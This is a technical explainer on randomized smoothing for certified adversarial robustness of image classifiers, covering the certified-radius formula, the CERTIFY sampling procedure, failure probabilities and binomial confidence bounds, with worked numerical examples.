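# Monte Carlo estimation, abstention and sampling cost in randomized smoothing

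## Smoothed classifiers and why their certificates rest on samples

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It runs the ordinary classifier on many copies of the input, each with its own random noise, and returns the most common class. The proof depends on the probability that the ordinary classifier returns this class under noise. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a modern neural network, so users estimate it from a finite number of runs. Those runs account for most of the method's computation and for any remaining chance that a guarantee is false.

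These small changes are called adversarial perturbations. An attacker chooses them to change the classifier's answer, and they are often too slight for a person to notice. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read the sign as a yield sign. The usual measure of a perturbation's size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by about 3 per cent of the scale each.

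Many early defences were rules of thumb that later attacks broke, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still describes modern classifiers as highly sensitive to such perturbations. A certified defence proves that no perturbation up to a stated size, by any attack, changes the answer. One family of certified defences reasons through the network layer by layer, which requires access to its internals and often fresh work for each new architecture. Smoothing only requires running the network. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the paper lists 56 per cent of images as correctly classified and certified against perturbations of length 0.14 with smoothing, compared with 35 per cent with a layer-by-layer method. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ. Smoothing needed 2,000 runs per image, and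 the other method needed one.

### The two classifiers

The ordinary model is the base classifier, f. It takes an input x and returns a class. The smoothed classifier, g, is defined from f as follows:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c)

Here ε is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input. The noise level σ is the same for all inputs. The top class is the one f returns most often under noise, and its probability is p_A. The runner-up is the second most likely class, and its probability is p_B. If f returns "cat" for 90 per cent of all possible noisy versions of a photograph and "fox" for 5 per cent, then g returns "cat", p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.05.

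The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector has a length of about 194, while the certified perturbations have lengths around 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, suggest that the large random perturbations "drown out" the small adversarial ones. The noise also reduces accuracy. Cohen et al. trained their base classifiers on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may not classify noisy ones well, but the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 67 per cent at σ = 0.25 to 44 per cent at σ = 1.

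### From a probability to a radius

Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every perturbation shorter than the certified radius

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, gives the z that corresponds to a probability. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. Φ⁻¹ grows slowly but without limit as the probability approaches 1.

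Most work uses a simpler form. All the classes other than the top one share a probability of 1 − p_A, so p_B cannot exceed that amount. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B gives

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

which is positive only when p_A is above one half. For p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. The simpler form gives something away when several classes share the remainder: with p_B at 0.05, as in the cat example, the two-probability formula certifies 0.73.

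It is easiest to see why the formula works with two classes. Perturbing the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the guarantee depends on how much that shift can reduce the top class's 90 per cent probability. Among all base classifiers with the same p_A, the one that loses most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Only the noise along δ then matters, and its standard deviation is σ. After the shift, this worst-case classifier still returns the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.75, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to one half, where the guarantee ends.

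No formula that uses only p_A and p_B can certify a radius larger than R, because some base classifier with those probabilities has a smoothed answer that changes just beyond R. A particular g may still be robust well beyond its certified radius. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays constant, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to a classifier that returns one class with probability 0.75 whatever the input, so that every input gets a certificate even though the certificates are useless.

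The theorem's most important feature for the statistics is that it still holds when p_A is replaced by a smaller number and p_B by a larger one. Underestimating p_A therefore reduces the certified radius but keeps the guarantee valid, whereas overestimating it can make the guarantee false.

### Where the method came from

Three papers from 2018 and 2019 developed the method. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee, for a method they called PixelDP. They used differential privacy, a theory of how much one record in a database can influence a published result, and treated the pixels of an image as the records. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) derived a larger radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* using the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Cohen and colleagues then named the method randomized smoothing and proved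 the formula above.

The improvement came entirely from the mathematics. For the same base classifier and noise, with p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues certifies a radius of about 0.20, that of Li and colleagues about 0.52, and that of Cohen and colleagues 0.64. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives the largest radius that can be certified from the two probabilities alone, so getting larger certificates from the same f, without learning more about it, requires better estimates of those probabilities. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) still uses the 2019 sampling procedure, applying it to perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that help software recognise altered copies of an image.

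### Why nobody can compute p_A

The probability is easy to compute for a two-class linear classifier, f(x) = sign(w·x + b). Under Gaussian noise, p_A = Φ(|w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖)), and the radius formula then gives |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from x to the classifier's flat boundary. This certificate requires no sampling, but smoothing is also unnecessary because the distance can be computed directly from the original classifier.

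A neural network has no such formula. Its p_A is the share of the Gaussian cloud that falls in the region where f returns the top class. That region is an irregular shape in perhaps 150,000 dimensions, and it is defined only by the class the network returns for each point. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that computing probabilities over a network's outputs is in general #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, a task with no known fast algorithm. The underlying proof concerns the worst case for uniformly distributed inputs, so it does not by itself rule out a fast calculation for Gaussian noise around one photograph.

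The practical results are more discouraging than the theorem. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute bounds on such a probability that hold with certainty. Their method divides the input space into boxes and proves for each box that the network's output is acceptable throughout or unacceptable throughout. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, it took between 47 seconds and about six and a half minutes, and left a gap of 0.015 to 0.076 between the lower and upper bounds. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs, the gap was 0.08 to 0.65. Gaps of that size would greatly reduce the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.97 gives a radius of 0.94, but a p_A of 0.90 gives only 0.64.

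Other methods of this kind handle larger inputs better. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split cases by the signs of values inside the network rather than by regions of the input, and test this on classifiers of small images. They also note that sampling works with any network but needs more samples for higher confidence.

### Each run is a coin toss

Sampling works here because the problem, for all its dimensions, reduces to a very old one. Fix the input x and a class, say "cat". Draw some noise, add it to x, run f, and record whether the answer is "cat". The record is a toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p_A. Nobody knows the coin's bias, but it is the same on every toss, because x, f and σ stay fixed, and the tosses are independent, because each draw of noise is. The number of heads K in n tosses therefore follows the binomial distribution:

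P(K = k) = C(n, k) p_A^k (1 − p_A)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of n. The counts for all the classes together follow the multinomial distribution, the same model for a die with unequal faces. Neither the network's size nor the number of pixels appears in the formula. A larger network makes each toss dearer, but the number of tosses for a given precision depends only on the bias of the coin.

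Instead of counting votes, Lecuyer and colleagues averaged the scores between 0 and 1 that the network assigns to each class, and bounded the error with inequalities that hold for any quantity in that range. A vote count follows a binomial distribution whose only unknown parameter is p_A, a case statisticians have studied for about a century.

The count still leaves p_A uncertain. If f returns "cat" on 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, the natural estimate of p_A is 0.9. But even if p_A were exactly 0.9, the observed share would vary between batches with a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Shares of 0.88 and 0.92 would both be unremarkable, and at σ = 0.5 they correspond to radii of 0.59 and 0.70. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that finding the precise value would take infinitely many samples. A finite sample can give a lower bound on p_A that is very probably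 correct, and the theorem needs only a lower bound.

### The ideal classifier and the procedure

So nobody ever runs g itself. The smoothed classifier is defined by exact probabilities, and for a given f and σ it has one fixed answer at each input (ties aside). In practice, a computer runs a randomized procedure that draws noise, counts votes, and either reports a class and a radius for g or abstains because the votes are inconclusive. The version in general use guesses the top class from a small batch of noisy copies and bounds that class's probability with a separate, larger batch.

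The failure probability α is an upper bound on the chance, over the random draws of noise, that the procedure returns a class and radius that do not hold for g. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, which allows up to ten false certificates on average in a test set of 10,000 images, with no indication of which ones are false. The radius formula adds no risk because it is a theorem. An attacker cannot raise the risk either, as long as the procedure draws fresh noise for each query after the attacker has chosen a perturbation.

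The certificate guarantees g's answer within the radius, but the procedure that estimates g by sampling can still fail to return that answer. In the example with a radius of 0.64, g still returns "cat" after a perturbation of length 0.6, but in the worst case the probability of "cat" has dropped to 0.53. With a hundred samples, the procedure cannot reliably distinguish 0.53 from one half, so it will usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could force abstentions this way without changing g's answer.

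For a given vote share, certifying a larger radius R requires either more samples n or a higher failure probability α. Suppose that 90 per cent of the votes go to "cat", that σ is 0.5, and that α is 0.001. With 100 samples, a standard lower confidence bound puts p_A at no less than 0.775, which certifies a radius of 0.38. With 1,000 samples, the bound rises to 0.867 and the radius to 0.56. With 100,000, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, almost the 0.64 that exact knowledge of p_A = 0.9 would give. Raising α to 0.05 would increase the radius at 1,000 samples only to just under 0.60. Even when the vote is unanimous, n and α limit the radius that can be certified, however robust g is.

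## The certification procedure step by step

Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY. Its inputs are the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, the two sample sizes n0 and n, and the failure probability α. It works as follows:

1. Draw n0 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes for every class. The class with the most votes is the guess, ĉ.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes for ĉ. Call this count K.
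3. From K, n and α, compute a lower confidence bound L on the probability that f returns ĉ under noise.
4. If L is greater than 1/2, return the class ĉ and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

The first batch is the selection sample and the second is the estimation sample. For step 3, Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which inverts the binomial distribution. The resulting bound L exceeds the true probability with chance at most α. The simpler radius formula gives a positive radius when L is above 1/2, the threshold in step 4.

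Cohen and colleagues set n0 to 100, n to 100,000 and α to 0.001 by default. Certifying one image therefore takes 100,100 runs of the network, all but 100 of them in step 2. Later papers mostly keep this structure but reduce n. *Double Down on Defense* uses 100 selection samples and 5,000 estimation samples, again with α at 0.001, and Zargarbashi and colleagues use 50 and 1,950 in their ImageNet comparison. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes a small pilot batch followed by a much larger one as typical.

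### One photograph, start to finish

Suppose the input is a photograph of a cat, with σ = 0.5 and the standard settings. In the selection sample, f returns "cat" for 98 of the 100 noisy copies, so the guess is "cat". CERTIFY then discards these votes. In the estimation sample, f returns "cat" for 99,000 of the 100,000 copies.

The observed share is 0.99, and the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 is L = 0.98899. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98899) is about 2.290, CERTIFY returns "cat" with a radius of 0.5 × 2.290, or 1.145. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.163. Estimating p_A from a sample therefore reduces the radius by 0.018, about 1.6 per cent. The result is the same whether the other 1,000 votes all went to "fox" or were spread over hundreds of classes, because CERTIFY does not use the classes of those votes.

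If "cat" had received only 50,400 votes in the second batch, it would still have a majority, but L would be 0.4991, which is below 0.5, so CERTIFY would abstain. With 100,000 samples, the guessed class needs about 50,490 votes for a certificate. Abstaining just below this cutoff loses little, since an input just above it gets a radius close to zero. Even 51,000 votes would certify a radius of only 0.006.

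### Why the class and its bound need separate noise

The procedure uses separate batches to choose the class and to bound its probability, rather than one larger batch for both, because the confidence bound assumes the class was fixed before its votes were counted. Only then is K a binomial count whose success probability is the class's true probability. If the user picks the class after seeing the votes, K is the largest of several counts, and the largest count tends to belong to a class that got more votes in that batch than its probability would predict. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, call this a model selection bias and give it as the reason for the two sets of samples.

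The effect is easiest to calculate with two classes, "cat" and "fox", each with probability 1/2. Any certificate here is unfounded because neither class has a probability above 1/2. Suppose a user draws 100 noisy copies with α = 0.001. The lower bound exceeds 1/2 when a class gets at least 66 votes. If the user chose "cat" beforehand, the chance of a certificate is the chance of at least 66 heads in 100 fair coin tosses, which is 0.0009, within α. If the user instead picks whichever class wins, 66 or more votes for "fox" also produce a certificate. Both classes cannot get 66 votes, so the two chances add up to 0.0018. In general, using the same counts to pick the class and bound its probability raises the failure probability from α to 2α, or slightly less in practice because vote counts are whole numbers.

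The chance of error is at most 2α, regardless of the number of classes. As a class's true probability p goes from 0 to 1/2, its chance of reaching the cutoff rises at an increasing rate, to at most α at p = 1/2. A class with p below 1/2 therefore reaches the cutoff with probability at most 2pα. If every class is below 1/2, these bounds add up to at most 2α, since the class probabilities sum to 1. If one class has a probability above 1/2, the chance of overestimating it is at most α. The chance of certifying any other class is also at most α, since the other classes' probabilities sum to less than 1/2.

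The doubling happens only near a tie, and for most inputs the effect is far smaller. If "fox" has probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, its chance of getting 66 votes out of 100 is less than one in a million, and the second term is negligible. But the certificate is supposed to hold for every input, including one that an attacker has deliberately pushed towards a tie.

The user can avoid this selection bias by drawing a separate selection sample, which adds 100 runs to the 100,000, or by using a single batch and computing the bound at α/2, which lowers the radius in the cat example from 1.145 to 1.144. Both changes are so small that it hardly matters which method the user chooses, as long as they use one.

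Some descriptions of the method use the same samples to choose the class and to bound its probability. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure as drawing one batch of n noisy copies, predicting the most frequent class, and computing the Clopper–Pearson bound from that class's share of the votes. They call this "statistically sound", but as described it fails with probability up to 2α on a near-tie. Few people would notice at α = 0.001, but Park and colleagues run their sampling baselines at α = 0.25 in the main comparison, where the failure probability would be as high as 0.5.

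CERTIFY can use the same image in both batches as long as it draws new noise for the second. Zargarbashi and colleagues make the same point about a related problem, in which they tune a threshold with one set of noisy copies and check it with another. They reuse the calibration images in both phases and note that splitting the images as well would only shrink the calibration set.

### A wrong guess costs an abstention

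With only 100 copies in the selection sample, the guess will sometimes be wrong. Suppose f returns "fox" with probability 0.6 and "cat" with probability 0.4, so g's answer is "fox", but "cat" wins the selection sample. CERTIFY then counts the cat votes among 100,000 fresh copies. It will find about 40,000, compute a lower bound of about 0.395, and abstain because the bound is below 0.5. It would falsely certify "cat" only if "cat" got at least about 50,490 votes, almost 68 standard deviations more than expected.

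If the selection sample picks a class that is not the top class, that class has a probability of at most 1/2, because two classes cannot both have a probability above 1/2. Its lower bound can then exceed 1/2 only by exceeding the true probability, which happens with probability at most α by construction. A bad selection sample therefore makes CERTIFY abstain more often but never raises the chance of a false certificate above α, so no part of α has to be reserved for the first stage.

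n0 can be so small because it affects only how many certificates the user misses. The guess is also usually easy, since Cohen and colleagues observed that f usually returns the same class for most noisy copies of an input. If the top class has probability 0.9 and there is one rival, even ten copies give the wrong guess for fewer than one in a thousand inputs, and a hundred copies practically never do. With a hundred copies, the guess is wrong about 2 per cent of the time at a probability of 0.6 and about 16 per cent of the time at 0.55. Little is lost on these inputs, because with σ = 0.5 a p_A of 0.6 could certify a radius of at most 0.13, and a p_A of 0.55 at most 0.06.

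A larger n0 would recover some of these small certificates. A few hundred extra selection samples may be worthwhile if the aim is high certified accuracy at very small radii and many inputs are close to a tie. With 100,000 estimation samples, they would increase the total number of samples by well under 1 per cent.

### Proof of the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class ĉ and a radius R such that g(x + δ) = ĉ for every perturbation δ shorter than R.

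The proof takes the radius theorem as given. Once the outcome of the selection sample is fixed, the guess ĉ is a definite class with some true probability p. The estimation sample is independent of the guess, so K is binomial with parameters n and p, and the lower confidence bound satisfies L ≤ p with probability at least 1 − α. If L ≤ p and CERTIFY does not abstain, then L > 1/2, so ĉ has probability at least L and every other class has probability at most 1 − L, which is below 1/2. Hence ĉ is the top class. The radius theorem still holds with L in place of p_A, so it certifies the radius σΦ⁻¹(L) that CERTIFY returns. This argument works for any class the selection sample picks, so the probability of at least 1 − α also holds when that sample is random.

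The two batches must be independent only so that K is binomial given the guess. This no longer holds if the guess and K come from the same votes.

### What α covers

The failure probability α is for one run of CERTIFY on one input, over the random draws of noise. In 500 independent runs at α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 39 per cent. *Double Down on Defense*, which certifies 300 pairs of images for each of eight perceptual hashes, describes its confidence as "pointwise for each certified pair".

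If an answer depends on several runs of CERTIFY, their failure probabilities add up. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) combines a smoothed classifier with an ordinary, more accurate one, and uses a second smoothed model to choose between them for each input. The certificate requires both smoothed models to be right, so the method applies CERTIFY twice and runs each test at α/2.

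Fischer and colleagues face a much more severe version of this problem in image segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every pixel. If an image has N pixels and each gets its own certificate at level α, the chance that at least one is false can be as large as Nα. At α = 0.001, this bound reaches 1 for an image of 1,000 pixels, so it gives no guarantee for the image as a whole. Running each test at α/N restores the guarantee, but Fischer and colleagues found that this requires impractically many samples, because n must grow to keep the procedure from abstaining. They instead used statistical corrections designed for many simultaneous tests and let the model abstain on individual pixels.

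Proposition 2 limits to α the probability that a run of CERTIFY ends in a false certificate, where the runs include abstentions. It does not limit to α the probability that a returned certificate is false, although α is commonly misread that way. If the two leading classes have exactly equal probabilities on an input, CERTIFY abstains at least 99.9 per cent of the time, but any certificate it does return is unfounded. Similarly, if CERTIFY certifies only 100 of 10,000 test images for a poor classifier, up to ten false certificates are consistent with α = 0.001, and they could make up a tenth of the certificates returned. The distinction hardly matters when CERTIFY certifies half of a classifier's inputs.

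α overstates the risk of a false certificate. When L exceeds the true p_A, the radius is usually only slightly larger than p_A justifies. The certificate is then unproven, but it is false only if g changes its answer within the radius, which may not happen.

### From certified inputs to certified accuracy

Papers usually report certified accuracy at a radius r rather than single certificates. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a prediction that stays the same out to r. Nobody can compute this share exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute p_A, so Cohen and colleagues report the approximate certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which CERTIFY returned the correct class and a radius of at least r. This figure can be too high because some of the certificates it counts may be false.

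Their Theorem 6 corrects for this. Let m be the number of test inputs and Y the number that CERTIFY classifies correctly and certifies to radius r. For any ρ above zero, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

true certified accuracy ≥ (1/(1 − α)) × (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m))

The quantity ρ is a second failure probability, for the statement about the whole test set. If g is not both correct and robust to radius r on a test input, that input can enter Y only through a false certificate, which has a chance of at most α. There are at most m such inputs, so on average they add at most αm to Y, which accounts for the first α that the formula subtracts. The next two terms allow for the number of false certificates exceeding its average. They come from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities can rise above its mean. The factor 1/(1 −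 α) raises the bound slightly, because inputs on which g is truly robust cannot produce false certificates.

Cohen and colleagues applied the correction to an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, tested on 500 images, with α and ρ both at 0.001. The natural logarithm of 1/ρ is then 6.91, and the amounts to subtract are

- 0.0010 for α,
- 0.0053 for the square root, and
- 0.0046 for the last term,

which add up to 0.0109. At a radius of 0.5, the approximate certified accuracy in their results is 49 per cent, or 245 of the 500 images. The corrected figure is (0.49 − 0.0109)/0.999, or 48.0 per cent. So the correction costs about one percentage point.

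Most of that percentage point allows for bad luck, since the expected number of false certificates among 500 images is at most one half, or 0.1 percentage points. Part of it also comes from Bernstein's inequality, which is simple to compute but gives a looser bound than necessary. At worst, the number of false certificates behaves like the number of heads in 500 tosses of a coin that lands heads once in a thousand. The chance of five or more heads is about 0.0002, so with better than 99.9 per cent confidence at most four of the 245 certificates are false. That leaves at least 241 images, or 48.2 per cent.

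Cohen and colleagues plotted the curves with and without the correction, found that they almost overlapped, and left the correction out of their other results. This seems fair for their main figures, but the correction is roughly the same number of percentage points at every accuracy, so it is proportionally larger when accuracy is low. At σ = 1 and a radius of 3, it lowers their approximate certified accuracy from 12 per cent to 10.9 per cent. The correction shrinks as the test set grows, and would be about 0.2 points on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

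The corrected figure holds for one radius at a time. Dividing ρ by 20 would make a curve of certified accuracy hold at 20 radii at once, with the same overall confidence. For 500 images, this would increase the correction from 1.0 to about 1.3 points.

Theorem 6 also treats the test images as fixed, so its result covers only how many of these 500 images g classifies robustly. If the 500 were a random sample, the choice of images alone would give a certified accuracy of 49 per cent a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, about twice the correction for false certificates.

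## Confidence bounds for the top class probability

In the cat example, CERTIFY computed a lower bound of 0.98899 on the class's probability from 99,000 votes out of 100,000. Other formulas give different bounds for the same count, some with no real guarantee. The choice of formula matters most for inputs with large radii, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. At σ = 0.5, lowering the bound by 0.001 reduces the radius by 0.0013 when the probability is 0.6, but by about 0.018 when it is 0.99.

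### What the bound has to promise

A lower confidence bound is a rule that assigns a number L(k) to every possible count k from 0 to n. Its coverage at a probability p is the chance that L comes out no higher than p when p is the true value:

coverage(p) = P(L(K) ≤ p), where K is binomial with parameters n and p

The rule is valid if its coverage is at least 1 − α for every p between 0 and 1. Good average coverage is not enough, since an attacker may have chosen the input. Many textbook formulas do not meet this requirement. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, most of its methods have the promised coverage on average but fall short in some cases, with the Clopper–Pearson bound as the exception.

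### Inverting the binomial tail

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method discards every value of p for which the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one is below α. Suppose 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the class "cat" and α = 0.001. If p were 0.97, the chance of 990 or more votes would be about 0.00002, so the method discards 0.97. If p were 0.98, the chance would be about 0.01, so 0.98 stays. The lower bound is 0.9760, where the chance equals 0.001.

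In general, L(k) is the solution of

P(Binomial(n, L) ≥ k) = α

with L(0) = 0. The proof that it is valid takes a few lines. For a fixed k, the chance of k or more votes rises with p. So L(k) lies above the true p only if the chance of k or more votes, computed at the true p, is below α. Let k* be the smallest count for which this holds. The bound then fails exactly when K reaches k*, and by the choice of k* this happens with probability below α.

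The bound L(k) can be written more conveniently as a quantile of a Beta distribution, without the sum of binomial terms. If n random numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one for each noisy copy, and each number below p counts as a vote, then there are at least k votes exactly when the k-th smallest number is below p. The k-th smallest number follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, so L(k) is the α-quantile of that distribution, the value below which the k-th smallest number falls with probability α. Both *Double Down on Defense* and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* write the bound this way. The first lists k = 0 as a separate case, since a Beta distribution needs positive parameters.

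No simple formula gives the quantile, but software finds it in a negligible time compared with running the network. The usual call in statsmodels is

`proportion_confint(k, n, alpha=2*alpha, method="beta")[0]`

The factor of 2 is correct because the function returns a two-sided interval by default, with half of the stated error in each tail. CERTIFY uses only the lower end, which the final `[0]` selects, so passing 2α leaves α for the lower tail. Passing α would still give a valid bound, but one slightly lower than necessary.

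Two other mistakes are more dangerous. The function uses the normal approximation by default, so omitting `method="beta"` gives a different bound without any warning. Newer versions of statsmodels can also compute one-sided intervals directly. That option takes α itself, so a user who still passes 2α doubles the failure probability.

### Four bounds on the same votes

Three alternatives to Clopper–Pearson are common. With p̂ = k/n for the observed share, they are

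- Hoeffding: p̂ − √(ln(1/α)/(2n))
- Empirical Bernstein: p̂ − √(2S² ln(2/α)/n) − 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)), where S² is the sample variance
- Normal approximation: p̂ − z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001

The table gives each bound for 1,000 noisy copies at α = 0.001, with the certified radius at σ = 0.5 in brackets.

| Bound | 600 votes | 990 votes | 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.551 (0.064) | 0.976 (0.99) | 0.993 (1.23) |
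| Hoeffding | 0.541 (0.052) | 0.931 (0.74) | 0.941 (0.78) |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.522 (0.027) | 0.960 (0.88) | 0.982 (1.05) |
| Normal approximation | 0.552 (0.066) | 0.980 (1.03) | 1 (infinite) |

Hoeffding's bound is reasonable at 600 votes but poor at 990. It subtracts 0.059 from the observed share however many votes the top class gets, because it allows for the largest variance possible for a quantity between 0 and 1, which is 1/4. A vote has variance p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 that is 0.24, close to the maximum, but at p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 1/25 of the maximum. Hoeffding's bound would need about 17,700 samples with 99 per cent agreement to reach the 0.976 that Clopper–Pearson gets from 1,000. Even with 100,000 samples, it would certify a radius of 1.07 in the cat example instead of 1.145.

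The waste comes from simplifying Hoeffding's result, not from his method. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that Hoeffding's paper also derived a sharper bound, based on the distribution of yes-or-no outcomes. This bound gives 0.973 for 990 votes and exactly the Clopper–Pearson value for 1,000 votes.

The empirical Bernstein bound adapts to the variance, so it is tighter than Hoeffding's when the top class probability is near 1. But it uses part of α to estimate the variance from the sample, and its last term subtracts 0.018 here even when every vote agrees. Votes don't need a separate variance estimate, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome follows from its mean, and Clopper–Pearson uses that fact.

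The normal approximation gives the largest radius in every column, and it is the only one of the four methods that is invalid. The problem is slight at 600 votes, where the bound exceeds a true probability of 0.552 with probability about 0.0012 instead of 0.001. The approximation breaks down when the true probability is near 1. If all n votes agree, the estimated variance is zero and the bound is 1, so the certificate has an infinite radius. A class with true probability 0.999 receives all 1,000 votes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and the bound is too high each time, whereas the intended failure rate is 0.1 per cent.

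Even with 100,000 samples, the normal approximation still fails 37 per cent of the time at a true probability of 0.99999, and more often closer to 1. It is safe for predicting an average radius when planning, but not for issuing a certificate. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) uses it to study how the radius depends on the number of samples, because it gives a closed-form lower bound and Clopper–Pearson does not. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* builds on that analysis with the same approximation.

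### Why the "exact" bound is conservative

Statisticians often call the Clopper–Pearson bound exact because its guarantee holds for every finite n without approximation. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) defines exact coverage as coverage of at least 1 − α. For most values of p, the bound's coverage exceeds 1 − α, so the failure probability is below α and certified radii are smaller than they need to be.

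The cause is that votes are whole numbers. With n samples there are n + 1 possible counts, so the rule can return only n + 1 different bounds, while p can take any value in between. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, illustrates this with n = 2 and α = 0.05. The three possible bounds are then

- 0 for no votes,
- 0.025 for one vote, and
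- 0.224 for two votes.

If the true p is just under 0.224, the bound fails when both votes go to the class. This has probability p², which is almost the full 5 per cent error allowance. At p = 0.1, the probability of failure is only 1 per cent. At any p above 0.224, the bound cannot fail because no vote count produces a bound that high, so coverage is 100 per cent rather than the required 95.

The pattern is the same with realistic settings. For n = 100 and α = 0.001, the largest possible lower bound on p_A is about 0.93, and Voráček's plot shows that coverage stays at 1 when p_A is above that value. Robust inputs have p_A in this range, so the excess coverage reduces the certified radius most for them.

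### A bound that uses up the whole error allowance

Voráček removes the surplus by adding a little randomness to the bound, following an idea that Stevens published in 1950. Besides the n votes, the procedure draws one number W, uniform between 0 and 1, and takes as its bound the L that solves

P(Binomial(n, L) > k) + W × P(Binomial(n, L) = k) = α

With W = 1 this is the ordinary Clopper–Pearson equation for k votes, and with W = 0 it is the equation for k + 1 votes. The randomized bound therefore lies between the ordinary bound for the k votes observed and the higher bound for k + 1.

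In the example with two samples, suppose the true p is 0.5. The ordinary bound never exceeds 0.5, so it never fails. The randomized bound for two votes is √(0.05/W), which exceeds 0.5 when W is below 0.2. The class gets both votes with probability 0.25, and W is below 0.2 with probability 0.2, so the randomized bound fails with probability 0.25 × 0.2, which is exactly 5 per cent.

The same calculation works for any n and p. There is a count a for which the chance of more than a votes is at most α but the chance of a or more votes exceeds α. The bound fails whenever K is above a. When K equals a, it fails only if W is less than (α − P(K > a))/P(K = a). Multiplying this ratio by P(K = a) and adding P(K > a) gives a total failure probability of α.

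Voráček also proves that, for any value q below the true p, the randomized bound is at least as likely to exceed q as any other bound that uses the same votes and has coverage of at least 1 − α. TRI-ML's *Mathematical Background*, documentation for software that computes the same bound, gives the standard name for this property, "uniformly most accurate". The proof treats each q as a hypothesis to reject and applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two hypotheses. Since the radius σΦ⁻¹(L) rises with L, the randomized bound also has the best chance of certifying more than r, for any radius r below the one that p_A justifies.

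The randomized bound is optimal, but its practical gain is small. Voráček compared the two bounds on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using a 110-layer network with σ = 0.12 and α = 0.001. The difference was largest at high probabilities. Curves of certified accuracy against radius usually end in a sharp drop because every input with a unanimous vote gets the same maximum radius. The randomized bound spreads out the radii of those inputs.

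With that σ and 100,000 samples, Clopper–Pearson certifies every unanimous input to a radius of 0.457. The randomized bound certifies half of them beyond 0.460 and a tenth beyond 0.469. The gain is even smaller for inputs without a unanimous vote. In the cat example, with 99,000 votes, the randomized radius is at most 0.0002 larger than the ordinary one.

Because of the extra randomness, two runs with identical votes can return different radii, and near the threshold one may certify while the other abstains. When the vote is unanimous and W is below α, the equation has no solution, the bound is 1, and the radius is infinite. This happens too rarely to violate the guarantee, but one such input makes the average certified radius of the test set infinite. Setting a maximum radius beforehand keeps the average finite and leaves every certificate valid.

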